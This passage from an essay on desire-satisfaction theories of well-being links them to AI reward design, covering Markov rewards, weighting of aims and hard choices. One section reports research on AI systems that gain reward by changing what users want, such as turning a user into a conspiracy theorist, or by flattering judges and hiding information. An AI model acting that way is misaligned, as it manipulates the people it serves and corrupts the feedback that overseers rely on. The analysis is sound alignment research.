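People with depression often lose interest in most of what they used to want. Hemmerich describes Anna, who has lost all her desires and aversions except the desire to lie in bed all day, which is satisfied. Her average is 1 and her anti-frustration score is 0, the highest each rule allows. Anna is plainly not doing as well as possible. If a perfect score means that a person is, then neither rule measures how well people are doing. If she lost her last desire too, her average would be 0/0, which is undefined.

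The usual reply is that most people with depression want very much to feel better. Someone with a satisfied desire of strength 1 to stay in bed and an unsatisfied desire of strength 4 to stop feeling as she does has an average of 0.2. This probably explains why many depressed people are badly off. But one case like that of Anna, who has stopped minding how she feels, is enough for the objection. Another reply is to count the desires she had before she fell ill. But then a woman who had been depressed all her life would have no earlier desires to frustrate, and would count as better off than a woman who fell ill at thirty.

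The total and difference rules do better here. They give Anna a low positive score, which she could raise by coming to want more things and getting them. Hemmerich argues that no rule can avoid calling her perfectly well off unless it counts new satisfied desires as a gain. All her current desires are already satisfied, and forming unsatisfied ones wouldn't help her, so only new satisfied desires could make her better off.

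This verdict is a problem for people who accept desire theories because they think that nothing can be good for a person who is indifferent to it. Anna doesn't care about tennis, yet the total rule seems to imply that it is bad for her that she no longer wants to play. One answer is that tennis does nothing for Anna as she is, but a life in which she wanted to play and did so would contain a good that her present life lacks. It would be a good because she would want it. Philosophers dispute whether this answer keeps enough of the original idea. Barrett (2021), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, argues that the total rule avoids critics' objections about gaining and losing desires, and that people who base well-being on a person's own attitudes should adopt it.

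A mixture of the two rules, such as a weighted sum of the average and the total, is only a compromise. Giving the total more weight puts Anna further below someone with a full life, but it also lowers the hermit with his ten satisfied desires.

### A pill against wanting to be free

In Hemmerich's example, a prisoner named Beth strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel and would probably succeed. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Her other desires would be about equally frustrated inside and outside prison. Hemmerich argues that, under the anti-frustration rule, Beth should take the pill, which seems absurd.

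Suppose her desire for freedom has strength u, her desires have total weight W, and the satisfied ones have total weight T. Let p be the chance that the escape succeeds, and assume that a failed attempt leaves her as she was.

| Rule | Gain from the pill | Expected gain from the tunnel | The tunnel is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | p × u | p is above 0 |
| Difference | u | 2 × p × u | p is above 1/2 |
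| Average | T/(W − u) − T/W | p × u/W | p is above T/(W − u) |
| Anti-frustration | u | p × u | never |

Under the average rule, she should try the tunnel only if its chance of success is greater than the share of her other desires that are satisfied. If she has seven other desires, each of strength 1, and six are satisfied, she should take the pill unless the tunnel has a better than 86 per cent chance of success. If all her other desires are satisfied, she should take the pill whenever the tunnel carries any risk of failure. Hemmerich says that only the anti-frustration rule has this absurd implication, but the average rule also has it in this case, and comes close to it when most of her other desires are satisfied.

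A defender of the anti-frustration rule can point to other desires Beth is likely to have. If she also wants, with strength v, not to have her wishes altered by a pill, and this desire survives the treatment, she gains only u − v by taking it. We may also resist the pill partly because we think she could be free. A pill seems less absurd for a pianist who has lost a hand and longs to play again. Still, Beth might have no desire about pills, and then even a tiny risk of failure would make taking one the better option under the rule.

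People also adjust to bad circumstances without pills. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and, in one version, loses his taste for them. Philosophers call desires adaptive when people have fitted them to what is available. Adaptive desires are a problem for desire theories in general, because people who have learned to want only what poverty or oppression allows them may have few unsatisfied desires. The total rule has an advantage here, because under this rule the fox gains nothing by losing his taste for grapes and would have gained by eating them. Barrett briefly suggests that the rule may be able to handle adaptive desires.

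The total rule gives no credit for losing an unsatisfied desire, but it gives full credit for replacing it with an equally strong desire that is satisfied. Suppose a different pill replaces Beth's desire for freedom with an equally strong desire to stay in prison. If W is 10, T is 6 and u is 3, the satisfied weight rises from 6 to 9 and W stays at 10, just as if she had escaped. All four rules then give the pill the same score as a successful escape and rank it above a tunnel that might fail. So the choice between total and average matters less for adaptive desires than it first seems.

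One could refuse to count desires that came about in the wrong way. Beth's new wish to stay would then carry no weight. But she would seem to lose something if the guards later moved her against that wish. Satisfying the wish now may therefore benefit her, even if giving it to her did not.

### Desires that are satisfied as soon as they exist

Pills would be unnecessary if a person could improve her life by wanting what she already has. Hemmerich calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is satisfied when the person forms it. Gertrude, at 80, forms the desire to live past 70, without feeling glad or grateful that she has done so. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. If she had six of ten desires satisfied beforehand and each new one has strength 1, her total rises from 6 to 10, her difference score from 2 to 6 and her average from 0.6 to 0.71. Only the anti-frustration rule implies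 that she is no better off. If that is correct, the other three rules are mistaken.

Defenders of these rules could try to exclude such desires, and Hemmerich considers several ways of doing it:

- A theory might count only desires that would survive full information. Gertrude knows how old she is, so hers would survive.
- It might count only desires about one's own life. Gertrude's desires are about hers.
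- Heathwood counts only desires for things that really appeal to the person, as opposed to mere dispositions to act. This may exclude the desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. But Hemmerich recalls wanting a famous equation to be true because it was beautiful, and the equation had been true all along.
- A theory might simply exclude desires that are satisfied when formed. Then a strong desire to live past fifty would count if a woman formed it one second before her fiftieth birthday and not if she formed it on the birthday itself. Extending the exclusion to every desire that is almost certain to be satisfied would remove that oddity, but also the value of a favourite lunch that one is sure to get.

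A more promising reply to the series is that the desires overlap. Anyone who lives past 70 has lived past 65, 60 and 55, so Gertrude arguably has one desire for a long life. The strengths of its parts should then add up to no more than the strength of the whole, which would stop her from raising her score without limit by naming more birthdays. But this reply doesn't address the first desire, and a determined person could still acquire unrelated ones.

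It may be better to say that gaining satisfied desires can be good, but that Gertrude's desires look worthless because they have so little substance. Someone who learns chess from a friend, comes to love it and plays every week seems better off than she would have been without the new desire. But a rule that counts only a desire's strength and whether it is satisfied gives her love of chess the same value as an equally strong, satisfied wish about birthdays.

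### Whether a satisfied desire is better than none

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having that preference are equally good. In one of his examples, a pill makes Kate want the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House to be red, and somebody paints it red for her. It is hard to see what good this does her. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige writes that what matters about preferences is that "they don't have a frustrated existence".

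Kate's case leads to the anti-frustration rule. Three outcomes differ only in her wish: she has it and the tree is red, she has it and the tree is not red, or she does not have it. If having the wish satisfied is better than having it frustrated, but no better than not having it, then not having it is also better than having it frustrated. Satisfied desires therefore add nothing, while frustrated ones make an outcome worse. Singer compares this to a ledger in which each new desire is a debt, and satisfying the desire only pays the debt off.

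The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the comparisons. The easiest to deny is that satisfied desires never add anything, since the chess player seems to be a counterexample. Fehige could reply that chess helps her only by serving desires she already had, perhaps for company or excitement. That is possible, but the same would have to be true of every good thing that people learn to want, even as infants, when they have hardly any earlier desires to serve. The rule also implies that a life with every desire satisfied is no better for the person than never having existed. Kate's example alone seems too weak to establish this, since one can think her pill was useless without thinking that satisfying a desire is always useless.

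In 1989 the philosopher Brian Barry described a less pessimistic position. He suggested that it is good to satisfy the desires people have, but that there is nothing good about creating desires in order to satisfy them. This position is attractive because it holds that the world should fit people's desires, whereas Beth's pill makes her desires fit the world. It also explains why she might find the pill alien, even if she could see that she would be content afterwards.

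Barry's position is difficult to turn into a rule. Suppose Ana persuades Cleo to want a pond. In Barry's view, Ana does Cleo no good by giving her this desire, even if plan X then satisfies it. But once Cleo has the desire, a pond seems good for her. And if Ben knows that Ana will persuade her, he seems to do Cleo a favour by digging a pond before she wants one. The new desire must therefore count when Ben acts but not when Ana does. A rule that counts only present desires can't achieve this because it makes Ben's digging worthless, and a rule that counts all the desires Cleo will ever have gives Ana credit for creating one.

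One repair is to let each chooser count only desires that will exist whatever that chooser does now. Ana must leave out Cleo's desire for a pond, because its existence depends on what Ana does, but Ben may include it. The same desires then count for all of a chooser's options, so if their strengths are also fixed, the total weight is fixed again and the four rules agree in every choice. This is a considerable advantage for a town council that wants to choose a plan without paying people to want less.

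The repair is odd as a theory of how well Cleo's life is going, because the same pond adds to her welfare when Ben assesses it but not when Ana does. As a rule of choice, it avoids that oddity but needs a further clause about harm. If Ana makes Cleo want a pond and then doesn't build one, she seems to have wronged Cleo, and a rule that ignores every desire Ana creates would not count that wrong. The rule could ignore only the satisfaction of such desires and still count their frustration, but then the total weight would no longer be fixed, and the chooser would have moved closer to Fehige's view.

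Dorsey places the restriction in a theory of what people have reason to do for their own sake, rather than in the theory of welfare. He considers an athlete who can pursue Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey accepts that the pill would give the athlete a higher level of welfare, but denies that the athlete has reason to take it for his own sake. Many people will agree that he has no such reason, but they are also likely to doubt that the pill makes him better off. If it really did, it would be strange for his own interests to give him no reason to take it.

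### An agent that can change what people want

A town council that ranks plans by the desires they satisfy may never think of changing those desires, but an artificial agent that searches for high scores might find this option by trial and error. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the arrangement. Her conflict between health and fast food is gone because she no longer wants to eat well.

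To analyse such cases, they extend the usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions over time, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. Their model allows the person's cognitive state, written θ, to change, partly because of what the agent does. This state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action, and each value of θ has its own reward function. If no way of acting is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have, someone has to decide which of them should count.

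In their main example, Bob can be in his natural state or in the state of a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Suppose Bob scores each step by the desires he has at that step. Showing him the material scores −100 the first time, because he does not yet want it, and 100 each time after that, because by then he does. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 900 = 800. Whenever there are more than two steps to plan for, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

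Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where the agent can change the person's reward function from one to the other and nobody can undo the change. If the long-run average reward after the change can be even slightly higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. This is because making the change loses only a limited amount of reward, whereas the gain accumulates with every further step.

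The same reasoning applies to the neighbours, and the incentive depends on the rule. Suppose an agent runs the garden in plan X and receives its average satisfaction as a reward every year. It could give up the first year's reward to run a campaign that makes Ben stop wanting his parking space and workshop. After H years it would have 0.75 × (H − 1) with the campaign and 0.6 × H without it, so the campaign brings more reward if the agent plans for more than five years. An agent rewarded by the total would never run it, because the total doesn't rise when Ben stops wanting things. But if the agent could give up a year's reward to make Cleo want two things already in the garden, it would have 8 × (H − 1) instead of 6 × H, which is more if it plans for more than four years. Rewarding the total therefore still gives the agent an incentive to make people want whatever is easy to supply, though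 not to make them want less.

So an agent rewarded for satisfaction has the same kind of incentive as in the philosophers' examples. It may also have an incentive to produce only the signs of satisfaction. On the standard view, Alice's desire to be healthy is satisfied only if she is healthy, but a training process usually has access only to clicks, ratings or other signs of approval. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning typically receive a reward for engagement at each moment. Language models trained on people's judgements of their answers may earn more reward by flattering the judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a judge does not notice a mistake, the system may raise its reward without changing or satisfying her desire.

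An incentive in this sense is about what an optimal policy would do, and the numbers in Bob's case are assumed. A trained system may not learn how to influence people, or may lack the power to do it. How strongly the incentive affects a particular system is an empirical question.

One possible remedy is to shorten the agent's planning horizon, since an agent that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But a short horizon does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts a user now but makes her trust the system less later, and an agent that looks one step ahead takes only the click into account. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They therefore also compare eight objectives that specify whose evaluation the agent should maximise.

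| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | it can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | it can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts | the person as he or she would have been at each step without the agent | it gives up on improving that development, and influence can still pay |
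| Constrained real-time | the person at each step, but the agent may not alter how the person develops | often only doing nothing remains |
| Myopic reward | the person now, with no look ahead | clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one state of mind chosen as the right one | someone must justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | every state of mind the person could reach | often only doing nothing remains |

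Scoring everything by the person's initial wishes protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the system scores best by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he changes his mind. The system may even score better by changing the person so that he no longer has the wishes it is trying to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward by his initial wishes will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant will go on encouraging him.

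The natural-shifts objective is close to the proposal that a chooser should count only desires that do not depend on the choice. It scores each step by what the person would have wanted at that time if the agent had done nothing, so the agent cannot earn reward by creating convenient wishes. But the agent can still change a person's desires, without aiming to, by satisfying one of them. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant still has a reason to make him one, and he still ends up hating it.

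Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows an agent to influence a person's desires if its policy is unambiguously desirable, meaning that it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the agent should choose one that no other improves on under some of these reward functions without being worse under others. This would allow a tutor to change what a pupil wants to read, as long as the pupil would approve before and after. But it also rules out a policy if there is any state of mind the pupil could be brought into, however unlikely, in which they would rate it below doing nothing. If the pupil could come to hate books so much that they would rate any lesson as worse than none, the tutor may not teach at all.

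## Maximising a reward function when aims conflict

An agent is maximising a reward function when it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because doing so yields more reward over ten steps. Computer scientists describe such agents with a standard model, which can also represent an agent that must pursue several aims at once.

### States, actions and rewards

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out the usual version of the model, a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a), a single number, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action.

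Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return on a whole course of events is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The reward is "Markov", which means that it depends only on the current state and action and not on anything that happened earlier.

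Average satisfaction can serve as the reward. Suppose an agent picks a plan for the neighbours' plot every year, and changing plans carries no penalty. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.6 every year is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Keeping plan X forever therefore returns 6, while Z returns 5 and Y returns 4. So the two approaches can coincide. They can differ in where the numbers come from, whether they have a limit, and how they add up over time.

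A designer can reward an agent for anything she can measure, such as kilograms of tomatoes, whether or not anyone wants it. Even a reward based on data from people need not reflect their desires. Butlin (2021) points out in *AI alignment and human reward* that people have desires and preferences of various kinds, and that if they learn by reinforcement, they also have reward functions. A person's reward function could conflict with her desires. For example, nicotine may reinforce a smoker's habit although she wants to quit, and an agent that served her reward function might then buy her cigarettes.

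The result also depends on how satisfaction is added up over time. Suppose someone has ten desires one year, six of which are satisfied, and only one desire the next year, which is also satisfied. The yearly averages are 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.8, but the proportion satisfied over both years is seven out of eleven, or 0.64. Summing yearly averages gives the year with one desire as much weight as the year with ten.

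The choice of zero made no difference to the ranking of the three plans, but it matters if the agent can end the process. Suppose the agent can sell the plot, after which it receives no reward. Under the total rule, plan X brings 6 a year, so the agent should never sell. Under the anti-frustration rule, X brings −4 a year and Y and Z bring even less, so the agent should sell at once, although selling gives none of the neighbours anything they want.

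### Which preferences a reward can represent

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for. It starts from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. Let A, B and C be outcomes, or gambles over outcomes.

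- **Completeness:** the chooser prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** her preference between A and B stays the same if she will get C instead with some fixed chance, whichever of the two she picks.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

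Someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function's scale and zero are arbitrary.

Bowling and colleagues treat outcomes as histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Given the four axioms, one can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true, but the agent may need to remember the whole history to work out its reward.

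A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same step t comes before A and before B. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary with the step. The step may shrink the difference between the two futures, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount of this kind, represents them.

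Given the theorem, whether a reward function can express a goal depends on whether the axioms hold. One objection is that people often violate them. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational behaviour does not prove that the goal is irrational. This answer is fair for a gambler who miscalculates, but less convincing for a town that wants a garden after a year of parking and parking after a year of gardening. The town has made no mistake, yet it violates the fifth axiom because its preference reverses depending on last year's plan.

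### Setting the weights

When preferences form a cycle, no option is best. A reward function on finitely many options avoids this problem because it assigns each option a number, and at least one option must have the highest number. The agent therefore doesn't have to resolve conflicts between aims, because whoever decided how much each aim contributes to the reward has already resolved them.

The usual way to combine conflicting aims into one reward function is linear weighting, which multiplies the score for each aim by a fixed weight and adds the results. Here, each neighbour's score is the share of that neighbour's desires that a plan satisfies, and the three weights are positive and sum to 1. Plan X's total is Ana's weight, Y's is 1 minus Ana's weight, and Z's is 0.5 whatever the weights are.

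| Ana's weight | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Z can tie for first but never wins outright, as with desires of unequal strength. If Z satisfied four of Ana's desires instead of three, it would win whenever her weight was between 3/7 and 3/5. If it satisfied only two, it would lose whatever the weights, though it would still be the only plan that gave each neighbour something.

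Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who study agents with several rewards, raise this problem for learning agents in general. In some environments no set of weights leads an agent to a particular policy, even if that policy is the best compromise. Where suitable weights exist, they may be hard to find, because behaviour can change very unevenly as the weights change. Moving Ana's weight from 0.49 to 0.51, for example, replaces a car park and a lawn with a garden. Sutton had told Vamplew and colleagues in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their paper responds to *Reward is Enough*, in which David Silver, Sutton and others argue that maximising a single reward is sufficient for intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

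In practice, engineers often choose the weights by trial and error. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), the planning software of a self-driving car typically adds up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably in test scenarios. The weights also distribute risk, although nobody claims that they reflect a defensible judgement about how to do so.

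There is still a serious argument for weighted sums, from the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. As *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) explains, it follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. If each neighbour cares only about the expected share of their own desires that is satisfied, all three are indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y. The group must then be indifferent too, so Z can't be strictly best. Anyone who prefers Z because it gives everyone something must either reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, as rules that favour the worst off do, or deny that these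 shares measure everything the neighbours care about.

### Taking turns

The neighbours might also take turns, with plan X in odd years and plan Y in even years. No reward that depends only on the current plan can make alternating strictly the best policy. If one plan has a higher reward, using it every year gives a higher return than alternating. If the rewards are equal, using either plan every year does just as well. This holds for any discount factor and however the designer arrived at the two rewards.

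Including last year's plan in the current state solves this problem. The agent can then receive 1 for choosing X after Y or Y after X, and 0 for anything else, so only alternation earns the full reward every year. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the current state and the agent's choice.

Strict alternation requires remembering only one plan, but other aims require remembering more. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can collect a unit of one of two rewards at each step and aims to make the smaller total as large as possible, so it has to know which total is behind. Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that should maximise one aim provided that another reaches a threshold by the end. The total for the second aim may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so something outside the agent has to keep count, and the agent receives no reward until the end. Until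 then, the reward can't show the agent which actions helped.

Remembering whole histories quickly becomes impractical. If an agent chooses among three plans each year, there are 59,049 possible histories after ten years. But there are only 66 ways to divide ten years among the plans, so an agent that needs only the number of years spent on each plan has far less to remember.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

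Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward, even in very small environments. Their best example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. For instance, a clerk might decide how to use a north plot every spring and a south plot every autumn. The town wants one garden and one car park, and does not mind which goes where. No reward that depends only on the plot and what the clerk does with it can express this preference.

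The returns on "garden north, car park south" and "car park north, garden south" add up to the same total as the returns on two gardens and on two car parks, because both sums contain the same four rewards. If the two mixed policies have the highest possible return, the other two must have it as well, since neither can exceed the maximum. The reward therefore can't make the policies the town wants the only optimal ones. Letting the clerk see in autumn what she did in spring would solve the problem, as memory did for taking turns.

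Such cases also arise outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can't infer from these results how often designers will face the problem, because the sets were drawn at random rather than from real tasks. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a fully described environment, finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

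Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the rule it replaces. They prove that a Markov reward can do this for a rule that combines several rewards only if some fixed linear weighting of those rewards gives the same order.

Suppose the town counts how many neighbours can expect at least half of what they want. Plan X scores 1, Y scores 2 and Z scores 3. A fair coin toss between X and Y also scores 3, because each neighbour can then expect half of what they want. But under a single reward function, the toss's expected reward is the mean of the rewards for X and Y, which is lower than the reward for Z if Z beats both. So no reward function over the plans can rank Z above both X and Y but equal to the toss.

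A town that only wants the agent to pick Z can avoid this problem by assigning 1 to Z and 0 to the other plans. Skalse and Abate accept that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. They care about the whole ranking because an agent in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so its behaviour also depends on how the reward ranks the others. That matters to a robot's designer, but much less to a town with three plans. However, the town's reward also does not depend on what the neighbours want, so it gives no guidance if somebody proposes a fourth plan.

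Some of these rules also violate the axioms directly. Bowling and colleagues show this for rules that maximise one thing subject to a guarantee about another. For example, the town might satisfy as many of Ana's desires as possible, provided that Cleo's expected share is at least one half. It then prefers Z to X, because X gives Cleo nothing. If each plan is mixed with an even chance of Y, the mixture with Z gives Ana an expected share of 0.25, and the mixture with X gives her 0.5. Both mixtures meet the guarantee to Cleo, so the town now prefers the one with X, which violates independence. If the guarantee must hold in every outcome, not just on average, the reversal disappears but continuity fails, because even a tiny chance of X rules a gamble out.

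Risk aversion raises a similar difficulty. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected value. Economists usually represent this with a utility function that flattens as the total rises. Skalse and Abate prove that no change to the reward at each step can reproduce this effect for every possible course of events, at least if γ is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state includes it.

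### Aims that fade at different rates

Even a plain weighted sum goes wrong if delay matters more for one aim than for another. Pitis imagines an agent that can work or play each day, with equal weight on each aim. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Course of action | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
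| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best course is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it keeps putting off work and ends up following the worst of the four courses.

Pitis proves that no way of combining aims without memory avoids this in general. If the aims can have any discount factors, no overall preference can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions while also giving every aim some influence and ranking tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow. The problem does not arise if all the aims have the same discount factor.

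Pitis's remedy is to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor each day. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing one more day before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. This method requires the agent to track only one extra number for each aim.

The remedy is less attractive when the aims belong to different people. Suppose that Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and that they start with equal weights. After five years Ana's weight is about nineteen times Ben's, although Ben still needs parking just as much. Keeping to the original plan therefore disadvantages the less patient person. Pitis objects more generally that later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests gradually replacing old weights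 with present ones.

### Bounded and unbounded rewards

Average satisfaction can't exceed 1 in any year, however large Ana's garden grows. Many rewards have no such limit. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that receives 1 for every round pebble it collects, and might eventually build a corporation to collect more. Silver and his co-authors use this example to illustrate how a simple reward could produce sophisticated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues find it alarming, because the agent's reward always increases with more pebbles and depends on nothing else.

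Adding a second aim does not help much if both rewards grow without limit. Suppose a gardener divides her weekly hours between vegetable beds, which need 6 hours, and a lawn, which needs 4. She spends v hours on the beds and l hours on the lawn.

| Reward | Formula | Best division of 10 hours | Best division of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 3v + 2l | 10 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Capped | 3 × min(v, 6) + 2 × min(l, 4) | 6 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
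| Penalty for missing each target | −(v − 6)² − (l − 4)² | 6 and 4 | 5 and 3 |

Maximising the unbounded reward means spending every hour on the beds, because an hour there always adds more reward than an hour on the lawn. Capping the reward leaves time for the lawn once the beds have had enough, but when there are too few hours for both, the whole shortage falls on the lawn. The squared penalty spreads the shortage across both, because each further missing hour adds more to the penalty than the one before. It also penalises too much gardening.

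An upper limit alone therefore doesn't produce compromise. Each neighbour's share of satisfied desires has an upper limit, but a weighted sum of these shares still picks X or Y, because every satisfied desire up to the limit adds the same amount. The curve in the last row does produce compromise, and it is compatible with a Markov reward because it applies to each week separately. A curve applied to a whole season's hours would again require a record of past weeks.

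### Language models with several bounded aims

Much of the worry about runaway maximisation concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. Many people expect language models to be safer because they predict the next piece of text and do not pursue a lasting objective. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and others tested this assumption by giving language models simple control tasks that lasted many steps. In some tasks, the model had to keep one quantity near a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady. In others, it had to keep several quantities near their targets or balance aims that had no upper limit.

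The models seemed to understand such tasks and often began well. Over long runs, however, they drifted towards increasing a single quantity without limit, especially when there were several aims. In terms of the gardener's table, they started near the last row and moved towards the first.

The cause is less clear. A model that maximises a hidden reward might behave like this, but so might one that repeats its recent actions because they fill its context. The tasks were also deliberately minimal, and newer models may do better than those available in 2025. Still, the results are evidence that a model can describe a bounded aim correctly but fail to keep acting on it.

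### Hard choices

A single reward ranks every pair of options, as completeness requires. Wang argues that some pairs have no such ranking. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student has to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depends on him. He finds neither option better, and the small-improvement test shows that he doesn't find them equally good either. If they were equally good, any slight improvement to one would make it the better option. But if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the war than he had thought, he would still be torn.

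Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Suppose the town council is torn in this way between plans X and Y, and adding a bench to X would not settle the choice. No set of weights can represent this attitude. A weight of 0.5 for Ana makes the plans tie, but then a bench that adds anything to the score puts X ahead. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incommensurable options.

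Pareto filtering avoids weights by discarding only dominated options, those for which another option is better for at least one aim and no worse for any other. It discards none of the neighbours' three plans. Wang objects that the filter treats hard choices, ties and easy choices alike. A plan that gave Ana and Ben everything and Cleo one of her two wishes would not dominate a plan that gave Cleo both and the others nothing, yet few councils would find it hard to choose between them. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and used the filter to remove the dominated ones. The remaining rules traded total deaths against fairness between regions, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers.

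The filter can even discard the best option if it compares the wrong quantities. Suppose a room can be anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees and everyone wants 20. A filter that treats warmer as better keeps only 25, and one that treats cooler as better keeps only 15. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026) constructs six problems with two measures each, and in some of them the filter discards the preferred option whichever direction counts as better on each measure. The fault seems to lie in filtering by degrees rather than in Pareto filtering itself, because 20 would survive if the filter compared how satisfied people were with each temperature.

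One reply a maximiser can make to Wang is that the student may simply not know which option is better. A council that thinks Ana's weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 can treat this like any other risk: X and Y both have an expected score of 0.5, and the bench again breaks the tie. Wang answers that the student could foresee the consequences of each choice exactly and still find it hard to choose, and reports that most philosophers in the field attribute the difficulty to the values themselves. But someone can know all the consequences without knowing how much each one matters, so the example does not quite rule out ignorance.

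The maximiser can also point out that the council has to do something, and that whatever it does will look like the result of some set of weights. This is true of a single choice but may not be true of several together. If the council would toss a coin between X and Y, and also between Y and X with the bench added, no single score explains both choices unless the bench is worth nothing.

A better reply is that such a council may lose out in a series of choices. Suppose it has X with the bench. Being torn between X and Y, it agrees to swap this for Y, and later to swap Y for X without the bench. It now has something it considers worse than what it started with. The council can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has given up. But then what it may choose depends on what it had before, so incomplete preferences, like taking turns, can require memory. This makes them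 more demanding, but it doesn't seem to make them irrational.

Wang adds that recognising a hard choice would not be enough. People sometimes deliberate until they prefer one option, without learning any new facts. An artificial agent could do the same only by changing its own objectives, and it is not obvious that anyone should want it to have that freedom.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

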